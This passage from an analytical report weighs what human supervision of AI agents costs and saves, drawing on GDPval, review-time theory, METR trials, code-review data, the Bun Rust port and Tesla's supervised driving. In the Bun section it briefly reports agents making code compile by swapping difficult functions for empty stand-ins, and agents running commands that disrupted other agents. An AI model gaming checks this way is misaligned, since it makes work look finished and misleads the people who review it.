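| Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed | 80.3% | 193 | 2.09x | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed | 84.9% | 175 | 2.32x | 57% |
| Perfect model, reviewed | 100% | 113.5 | 3.56x | 72% |
| GPT-5, not reviewed | 39.0% | 4.5 | 90x | 99% |

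These rates count ties as successes, which seems fair, since a result as good as the expert's is good enough to use. The 39% for GPT-5 evidently includes ties, because OpenAI later gave 38.8% with ties and 35.5% without. Ties matter more for GPT-5.2, which won only 49.8% of comparisons outright. If the expert accepted only clear wins, the speed-up from GPT-5.2 would be 1.28 times instead of 1.75.

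Newer models may also take longer than 4.5 minutes. OpenAI said only that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as an expert, so it could have taken up to 37 minutes. An expert who waited 37 minutes for GPT-5.5 would work just under twice as fast as by hand, but one who did something else in the meantime would lose no time to the wait.

All of these win rates come from OpenAI, which did not publish one with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that GDPval was missing from the launch materials. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, on which Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would lose about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons with Sol. Models that are better overall may therefore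 not keep getting closer to the ceiling on these tasks.

### Share of time saved and speed-up

The ceiling looks very different in the table's two right-hand columns. A speed-up of 3.56 times is only 4% of a speed-up of 90 times, but it saves 72% of the time, compared with 99%. A speed-up of *S* saves a share of 1 − 1/*S* of the original time, so most of the saving comes from the first few multiples. Going from 10 times to 100 times saves only another 9% of the original time.

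The share matters more when the volume of work is fixed. Suppose a department has to produce 1,000 of these documents a year, however quickly it can produce them. By hand they take 6,733 hours. With full review, they take about 6,000 hours using GPT-5 and about 2,900 using GPT-5.5. Dropping the review would save about 2,800 of the remaining 2,900 hours, because nobody would check the documents or redo the failures. That is less than the 3,800 hours GPT-5.5 would already have saved with full review.

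If GDPval's assumptions hold, the claim that supervised operation captures little of the value of a fixed volume of work was true of GPT-5, which saved 11%, but is not true of GPT-5.5, which achieves 57% of the possible saving under full review. A company using GPT-5.5 still has a reason to remove the reviewer, but the product is worth buying even with full review.

The speed-up matters more when cheaper work creates demand for more of it. An expert who works 1,800 hours a year can complete 267 tasks by hand, about 300 with GPT-5 and about 620 with GPT-5.5. With a perfect model they could complete about 950, because review would then take up all their hours. Without review, one copy of GPT-5 working the same hours would produce output for 24,000 tasks, and the company could run as many copies as it liked.

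Whether anyone wants 24,000 documents depends on the work. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, but it might want software to read every email a supplier sends. Even a perfect model's work costs about $87 a task with review, while GPT-5's costs 76 cents without it. Some tasks are worth more than 76 cents but less than $87, and no company will pay to have those done while an expert has to check each one. If there are a great many such tasks, most of the commercial value depends on removing the reviewer. GDPval can't show how many there are, because it includes only tasks that people were already paid to do.

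### Weak points in the estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved by combining averages they had measured separately, without timing any expert through the whole process. Trials with programmers have timed people from start to finish. Each average is also a proxy for a slightly different quantity.

The win rate is the least reliable stand-in, because an expert who can produce better work may still accept a result that is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to assess the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the person's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. Only about 29% described the result as bad or catastrophic. If experts had redone only those, they would have redone about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%, and GPT-5 would have made them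 2.2 times as fast. That is nearly the speedup the formula gives for GPT-5.5, so relaxing the standard from "at least as good as mine" to "usable" saves about as much time as several generations of better models.

The formula also assumes that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from scratch, though often they could correct a few figures or fix the layout instead. Lijo therefore treats repair time as unknown, anywhere from zero to a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speed-up between the published 1.12 times and 3.56 times. If the average repair took half as long as a redo, the speed-up would be 1.7 times. Lijo also objects that GDPval's calculation assumes a perfect review, whereas any real review misses some faults.

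The review time of 109 minutes is how long graders took to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files, rank two or more versions of the work and write detailed reasons for their choice. An expert who had set the task would know the background and have only one version to read. But a real reviewer, who has to sign the document and answer for it, might check some things more carefully than a grader. If review took 50 minutes, the ceiling on the speedup would rise to 7.4 times, and GPT-5.5 would make the expert 3.5 times as fast.

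The ceiling also rises if the company already reviews its people's work, as many do. Adding 109 minutes of review brings each task to 513 minutes without AI, and a perfect model would make the work 4.5 times as fast. The time an expert needs to do a task by hand is also uncertain. The formula uses 404 minutes, but elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. Using that number would raise the ceiling to 5 times and GPT-5's speed-up to 1.24 times.

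The estimate is also too favourable because the formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Suppose that half the tasks take one hour and half take 12.5 hours, and that the model succeeds on 60% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones. Its average success rate is still 39%, but most of its failures are on long tasks, so the expert spends an average of 320 minutes per task redoing work, rather than the 246 the formula gives. Adding the review makes the total longer than doing everything by hand. An expert who knew this would save time by giving the model only the short tasks, but those are a small part of the work.

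GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Real assignments often leave out such details too. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis made the same criticism. In the firm's own test, models must search thousands of files, and the best model completed 12% of the work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar test, in which models work on multi-week projects whose facts are scattered among emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Its work on many of the other 97% could still be usable after repairs, but if an expert had to redo them all, using the model would waste far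 more time than it saved.

The formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that amounts to fraud. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's losses in this category, or about 1.8% of everything it produced. If a company used the output without review, an average cost of about $20,000 per catastrophic error would wipe out the entire $361 that an expert would have charged for each task. The 90-fold speed-up is therefore a poor guide to what a company would gain by dropping review, at least with a model that makes catastrophic errors this often.

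### How long a reviewer should check

In GDPval's calculation, the reviewer spends 109 minutes however good the model is. A sensible reviewer would spend less time on work from a model that rarely makes mistakes. Lijo calculates how much less, using a theory of search that the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. He prepared his paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude.

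Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer takes an average of *f* minutes to find it. In Koopman's theory, the chance that the reviewer hasn't found the error after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*f*). If the reviewer finds it, the repair takes *r* minutes. If they miss it, it becomes an escaped error and takes up *c* minutes of somebody's time later.

Another minute of checking costs one minute. In return, it gives the reviewer a chance of about 1/*f* of finding an error that is still there, which would save *c* − *r* minutes. So it's worth continuing as long as the chance that the draft contains an undetected error is above

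*q*\* = *f*/(*c* − *r*).

The best checking time is *f* ln(*q*/*q*\*) minutes, the time needed to bring the chance down from *q* to *q*\*. If *q* is already below *q*\*, the reviewer should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets past review. The threshold *q*\* is then 5/590, or 0.85%. The table shows the best checking time for models of different quality.

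| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the model becomes 40 times as reliable, but just as many errors reach the customer. The reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time, because the point at which the reviewer stops checking depends only on how hard errors are to find and how much they cost. Once the model's error rate falls below the threshold, the reviewer no longer checks at all, and every further improvement means fewer errors reach the customer.

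The 3.56-fold ceiling therefore applies only while review takes 109 minutes. If a better model cut an expert's review to 30 minutes, the ceiling would rise to nearly 12-fold. There are many options between reading everything closely and reading nothing, and as models improve, companies can save much of the reviewer's time without removing the reviewer. But they need to know the error rate, which they can learn only by carefully checking many drafts.

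A company that wants fewer escaped errors should make errors easier to find, for instance by having the agent link each figure to its source. Halving the search time in Lijo's example halves the escape rate to 0.42% and cuts the time spent checking a model that errs in 10% of drafts from about 12 minutes to about 8. Better models, however, may make errors harder to find. The Decoder reported that weak models overlook whole files or produce unusable results, while strong ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by comparing several documents. Suppose a new model makes errors in 5% of drafts instead of 10%, but each error takes twice as long to find. The best checking time falls only from 12.3 minutes to 10.8, and the escape rate doubles to 1.7%.

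The exact numbers depend on Koopman's curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the AI model improved. The rate also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error they find, rising from 0.60% of drafts when 30% contain an error to 0.84% when 2% do. The analysis also assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that repairs always work. Real reviewers may not match it either, because people tend to miss rare targets in visual searches, and a reviewer who seldom finds an error may become worse at looking.

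### Checking too little

A reviewer who trusts the model too much saves time but lets through more errors. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the model makes a tenth as many errors as it does finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but misses ten times as many errors. When we include the time other people spend dealing with those errors, the work takes 33.5 minutes longer than it would with the right amount of checking. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to trust a model too little than too much. A company that records only its reviewers' time would see trusting the model too much as a gain.

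Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts did. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Warning the reviewer not to trust the stated rate barely helped.

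The experiment did not support the model's prediction that checks shorten gradually. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of cases, switching between the two somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. He could not test whether the escape rate stays constant, because a full check caught every planted error. The reviewer was also a program following prices written into its instructions, so its behavior is little evidence of how a tired accountant would check the same work.

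Some evidence comes from Lijo's reanalysis of an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have thought that a wrong answer in an experiment wasn't worth much checking, and the published data can't distinguish between these explanations. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100 problems. At that rate, the AI saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than it took to solve the problem without AI.

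## What do software teams gain when agents write the code and people check it?

People supervise AI agents more in software than in any other field. Software teams also keep good records of who wrote each change, who checked it and how long that took, so researchers can measure the whole process instead of combining separate averages the way GDPval did.

### METR's two trials

Programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI in controlled experiments, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). But in a randomized trial on real projects, tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial was run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed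 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when it was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

On these figures, the remaining human share, *h*, was about 1.19, close to the 1.15 that GDPval's formula gives for GPT-4o. But that trial used tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer agents, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

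METR warns that these estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It believes that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

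Agents also made the time harder to measure, since programmers often did something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes two hours, and the agent works alone for 90 minutes of that time. If the programmer can do other work during those 90 minutes, the task takes only half an hour of human time. A trial that records two hours would then greatly overstate *h*.

### How a queue forms

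Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. Suppose a team of ten works a combined 80 hours a day. Each change takes six hours to write and two to review, so the team completes ten a day. An agent then cuts the writing time to three hours per change.

If everyone keeps to the old timetable, the team writes 20 changes a day but still reviews only 10. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, a new one waits 20 working days for review, and customers have received no more changes than before.

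The team can stop the queue from growing by spending less time writing and more time reviewing. A change now takes five hours in all, so the team can complete 16 a day, or 1.6 times as many as before. Reviewing takes up 40% of the team's time instead of 25%. If the agent needed no help with the writing, the team could complete 40 a day, but everyone would have to review code all day.

Waits for review get longer well before reviewers run out of time, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, if reviewers can handle 12 changes a day and receive *x* a day, each change waits an average of 1/(12 − *x*) days for approval. That is half a day if they receive 10, a full day if they receive 11, and five days if they receive 11.8. A team that writes 18% more code could wait ten times as long for each approval.

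### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company with this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

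The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI raised each developer's output 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on only about one more day a month.

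By the end, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, each pull request cost about $708 before AI. With 1.46 times the output, it would cost about $512, including the agent, a saving of 28%. That is a good return for a supervised product if the extra pull requests are worth as much as the old ones and the company was still supervising as closely as before.

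The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The next table combines the growth in volume with the shares that He and colleagues report for each kind of review. It shows roughly what happened to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that replaced them.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
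|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Careful reviewing grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, the number of pull requests could have grown only 1.7 times. The rest of the growth depended on people checking less. AI reviewers partly made up for this, as the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

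Changes still queued for human review. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same developer. Among pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

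It is harder to say whether the lighter checking did harm. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Less checking may even have been sensible, since Lijo calculates that a reviewer should spend less time on work from a more reliable model. But people undo a change only after they notice a problem, and these measures would miss a slow build-up of faults or code that nobody understands. With heavy AI use, developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced.

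Other organisations also seem to be checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of their pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who submitted them, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and it later fell below 30%.

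AI reviewers may not reduce the load on human reviewers much. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. AI review may still help, since the teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try it.

### From code to releases

Review is only one step between writing code and delivering software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a programmer watches in real time, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. Together, these tools raised the number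 of commits (the small saved changes that make up a pull request) by 180%.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards the customer. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with more human effort. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output grows by a factor of

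[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more code, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues put σ at 0.25, so extra code replaces very little human effort, and ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, 2.8 times as much code multiplies the next stage's output by only 1.24, and unlimited code would multiply it by only 1.26. Better code-writing agents would then add almost nothing more at that stage, but a tool that cut the human work could still add a lot.

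The drop from 180% to 30% somewhat exaggerates the problem. The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%. A release can also contain any amount of new software, so a developer who publishes once a month may put more into each one. But the small rise in releases is uncertain. Of the real-time agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while GitHub's and OpenAI's had no detectable effect.

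Besides checking the code, people still have to decide what to build, test it with users and improve it until people want it, and this work also holds releases back. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. If users don't want more apps, removing human review won't create demand for them. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, Demirer suggests making teams smaller and moving people to the work at the end of the process. Both changes would reduce the bottleneck without removing the supervisor.

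### The Bun port

The best evidence that supervision can take little human labor comes from Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days from the first code to the finished version. He ran about 50 automated workflows, up to four at a time, with 16 copies of Claude in each, so one person was supervising 64 agents at the peak.

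Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand, or about 5,400 hours. If he worked 16 hours on each of the 11 days, *h* was about 0.03. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. At $15,000 a month, the three engineers would have cost $540,000 and Sumner's 11 days about $8,000, so the project cost around 68% less than it would have by hand. Replacing Sumner with an agent would have saved at most another $8,000, or 1.5% of the original cost. Nearly all the commercial value in this project was available with a human supervisor.

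All these numbers come from Sumner, who has an interest in the result. He created Bun, Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public. The figure of three engineers is his guess, and he says the team would never have done the job by hand. His 11 days exclude later work to fix faults and respond to security reviews. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release inside his own copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had shipped the port to customers, but it doesn't show what the port cost or how long it took.

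Sumner read only samples of the million lines that the agents added. Before they started, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write the rules down, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He then watched the workflows, and when he found a mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. One such change could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files. When some agents used commands that interfered with other agents' work, he banned the commands. Others made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

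### Tests in place of a reviewer

Bun was unusually easy to check because its developers had already written a very large set of automated tests, which run pieces of the program and compare the results with the right answers. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million such comparisons. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version without translation. The old code also showed exactly what each part of the new code should do. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejected many memory errors automatically.

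AI review alone would not have been enough. Two copies of Claude reviewed every line of the first draft, yet Sumner says none of it worked. This was not surprising, because he had barred the agents from compiling the code at that stage to save time. The reviewers did find serious bugs that the compiler had missed, but the agents still had to work through about 16,000 compiler errors and then 972 files of failing tests. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running.

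The tests mostly shifted human effort to an earlier date. Bun's developers had spent years writing them, and Sumner's 11 days do not include that time. It would be unfair to count all of it toward this project, though, because the tests already existed and the team will use them again.

Agents make this kind of investment more attractive. Suppose a team spends 400 hours writing tests that reduce the human review of each change from two hours to 15 minutes. The tests save those 400 hours after about 230 changes, which takes about a year at one change a day but less than 12 days for a team whose agents make 20 a day. In the ten-person team above, the shorter reviews would raise output from 16 changes a day to nearly 25, with a person still reviewing each one.

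Even Bun's tests missed some errors, because tests can catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Several others came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

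Automated checks are also less useful for new features, since nobody has written down the right answers. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Someone then has to check the tests, which may be quicker than checking the code but still takes an expert's time. Most software work is probably more like this than like the Bun port. Some companies still rely on automated checks, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM that forbid people to review its code.

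Having plenty of old code to compare with is not enough to make agents productive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be chance. The older projects also used older technology, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a project's age from that of its technology. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, also used mature projects.

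### How often the AI companies' own agents need help

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents heavily in their own research, and both have published measures of how independently the agents work. Over half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but people still supervise that work.

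Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so they are weaker evidence than the records outside researchers analysed at He's company. OpenAI's figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any time people spent on failures.

Converting either measure into *h* requires knowing how long people spent helping. Suppose an agent takes on a task that would take an engineer six hours, and needs one answer that takes the engineer five minutes. If the engineer has to watch throughout, as a safety driver does, *h* is 1. It falls to about 0.014 if the engineer can do other work until the agent asks, and one person could then look after dozens of agents.

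## What will customers pay for a system they must supervise?

Carmakers don't pay the people who supervise their cars, so they can profit from supervised driving if owners will pay for less effort and fatigue at the wheel. An AI agent may similarly free a user for half an hour while it works, even if the user then has to read everything it produced. If customers pay well for partial savings like these, a company can do good business without removing the need for supervision.

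### What car buyers say automation is worth

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017) asked 1,260 Americans to choose repeatedly between hypothetical cars that differed in price, energy efficiency and automated features. From these choices, they estimated that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation, though preferences varied widely.

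If the participants understood partial automation to mean a car they would have to watch, they valued supervised automation at 71% of full automation. They would pay only $1,400 more to stop watching the road, which seems too little. Someone who drives 30 hours a month for ten years spends 3,600 hours at the wheel, so $1,400 comes to 39 cents for each hour they could spend reading or sleeping instead. The participants had probably never ridden in a fully automated car and may have doubted that it would work. They may also have been thinking about the price of a new car rather than how they would use the time.

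*Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) puts a much higher value on those hours in a rough calculation. It assumes that customers will pay about $12 an hour not to drive, which is what American taxi and ride-share drivers earned. It estimates that automation reduces an electric car's range by about 30 miles, a loss that buyers might value at $3,000. The car would have to save its owner 250 hours to make up for that, which would take a little over eight months at 30 hours of driving a month. A supervised car would never make up for it this way, because it saves its owner no hours.

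For most private trips, $12 an hour is probably too high, since few car owners hire someone to drive them at that wage. In a global survey, the consultancy AlixPartners (2020) also found limited willingness to pay for self-driving cars, although respondents preferred full autonomy to partial.

Transport economists define the value of travel time as the amount a person would pay to make a trip an hour shorter. An hour of driving takes effort and uses time the driver could have spent on something else. A car that must be supervised removes some of the effort but still keeps the driver from doing anything else, so they would probably pay nearly as much as before for a shorter commute. Someone whose car needs no supervision might not mind a longer commute if they would have spent the time answering email anyway.

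Researchers can estimate what people will pay for automation by asking them to choose between trips. *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay* (2019) used a survey in which 1,507 New Yorkers chose between an Uber, a shared Uber and their usual way of travelling. The options varied in price, travel time and whether there was a driver. Researchers can learn from these choices how passengers value a driverless taxi, but not how much it's worth to stop watching the road, because Uber passengers already don't watch it. Removing the driver benefits passengers mainly by lowering the fare, while car owners get back the time they would have spent driving.

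### Tesla's supervised driving software

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that it requires active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". An American subscription costs $99 a month. Stumpf's *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* reports that Tesla used to sell the software outright, for as much as $15,000 and later for $8,000.

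The next table converts these prices and the survey results into dollars per hour, again for someone who drives 30 hours a month and keeps the car for ten years. It ignores inflation and interest.

| Measure | Amount | Per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, stated value | $3,500 once | $0.97 |
| Full automation, stated value | $4,900 once | $1.36 |
| FSD, last purchase price | $8,000 once | $2.22 |
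| FSD, current subscription | $99 a month | $3.30 |
| FSD, highest purchase price | $15,000 once | $4.17 |
| Taxi driver's earnings | – | $12.00 |

Subscribers pay more per hour for supervised driving than the average household said it would pay for full automation. Part of the reason must be that only people who like the product subscribe, while the survey averaged over everybody. But the subscription costs only 28% as much an hour as a taxi driver earned. A taxi company that removes a driver paid $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year saves $40,000 a year in wages, about 34 times what Tesla earns from a subscriber. The company then has to pay for the equipment and staff that replace the driver.

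Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD users at the end of September 2026, up from 1.28 million at the end of March, according to ITHome's *马斯克承认特斯拉 FSD 在华无领先优势* (2026). The September figure is about 17% of all the cars Tesla has ever sold, including some in countries where FSD isn't available. The share is far higher among new cars in North America. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) cites Tesla's shareholder presentation, which put it at over 75% of deliveries in the third quarter, compared with 55% in the second.

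Tesla has also made it harder to do without the software. Stumpf notes that new Teslas now come with only adaptive cruise control, so drivers who want lane-keeping on the highway must subscribe to FSD, even though a basic Toyota Camry includes it. Some of the $99 therefore buys a feature that other carmakers include in the price of the car. Every new Tesla also comes with a free month of FSD, and Tesla hasn't published how long subscribers stay, according to Gazzetta's *Το 75% των νέων αγοραστών Tesla στη Βόρεια Αμερική επιλέγει το FSD*. The share of owners still paying after a year would be much better evidence of what supervised driving is worth than the share who have it at delivery.

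About half of the 1.74 million FSD users subscribe, and the rest bought the software outright. If all the subscribers paid the American price of $99 a month, they would bring in about $1 billion a year, or 0.9% of Tesla's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The effect on profit is probably larger, since another subscriber costs Tesla very little, and ITHome attributes part of the quarter's improvement in car margins to FSD. One condition of Elon Musk's pay package is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, which would bring in $11.9 billion a year at the same price. Tesla may also value the data these customers supply and their continued responsibility for the driving, but subscription revenue doesn't include either benefit.

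The subscription is better evidence of what customers will pay for supervised driving than the old purchase prices are, because a buyer who paid $8,000 or $15,000 may have expected the car to drive itself unsupervised one day. Subscribers have less reason to pay for that prospect, since they can wait to subscribe until the unsupervised version exists. Hundreds of thousands of people therefore seem willing to pay a few dollars an hour for supervised driving itself.

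### Tens of billions of dollars from AI that people check

AI companies are a harder case for the argument. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion. It reached about $71 billion by the end of September and about $81 billion by the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which drew on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Claude Code, whose output programmers usually review, already had a run rate of over $2.5 billion in February, and more than half of that came from enterprises, according to Anthropic (2026).

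OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $17 billion at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies count revenue differently. Investors had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI and estimated its annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts it at roughly $50 billion for September.

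These sums show that supervised operation can earn a lot in absolute terms, at least for AI sellers, whose customers pay for the checking. Whether the sellers make a profit is less clear. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. But the loss includes spending on research for future models, so it doesn't show that the present ones are unprofitable to sell.

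It's also unclear how much of the revenue comes from supervised use. In September 2025 three-quarters of the companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing a whole report, according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). The rest asked it for information or worked on the task with it. The figure doesn't measure how much people check the work afterwards. A manager who delegates a report to Claude may spend two hours checking it or may send it straight to a client, so most of the business could be either supervised or unsupervised.

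Discretion also varies with the product and the task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people leave much more to Claude's judgment when it builds a website than when it translates a document, where the original text largely determines the answer. The report found that Claude processes more text for more valuable work. Since Anthropic charges most customers by the amount of text, it earns more from valuable tasks even though it doesn't price them by value.

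### How high revenue can be a small share

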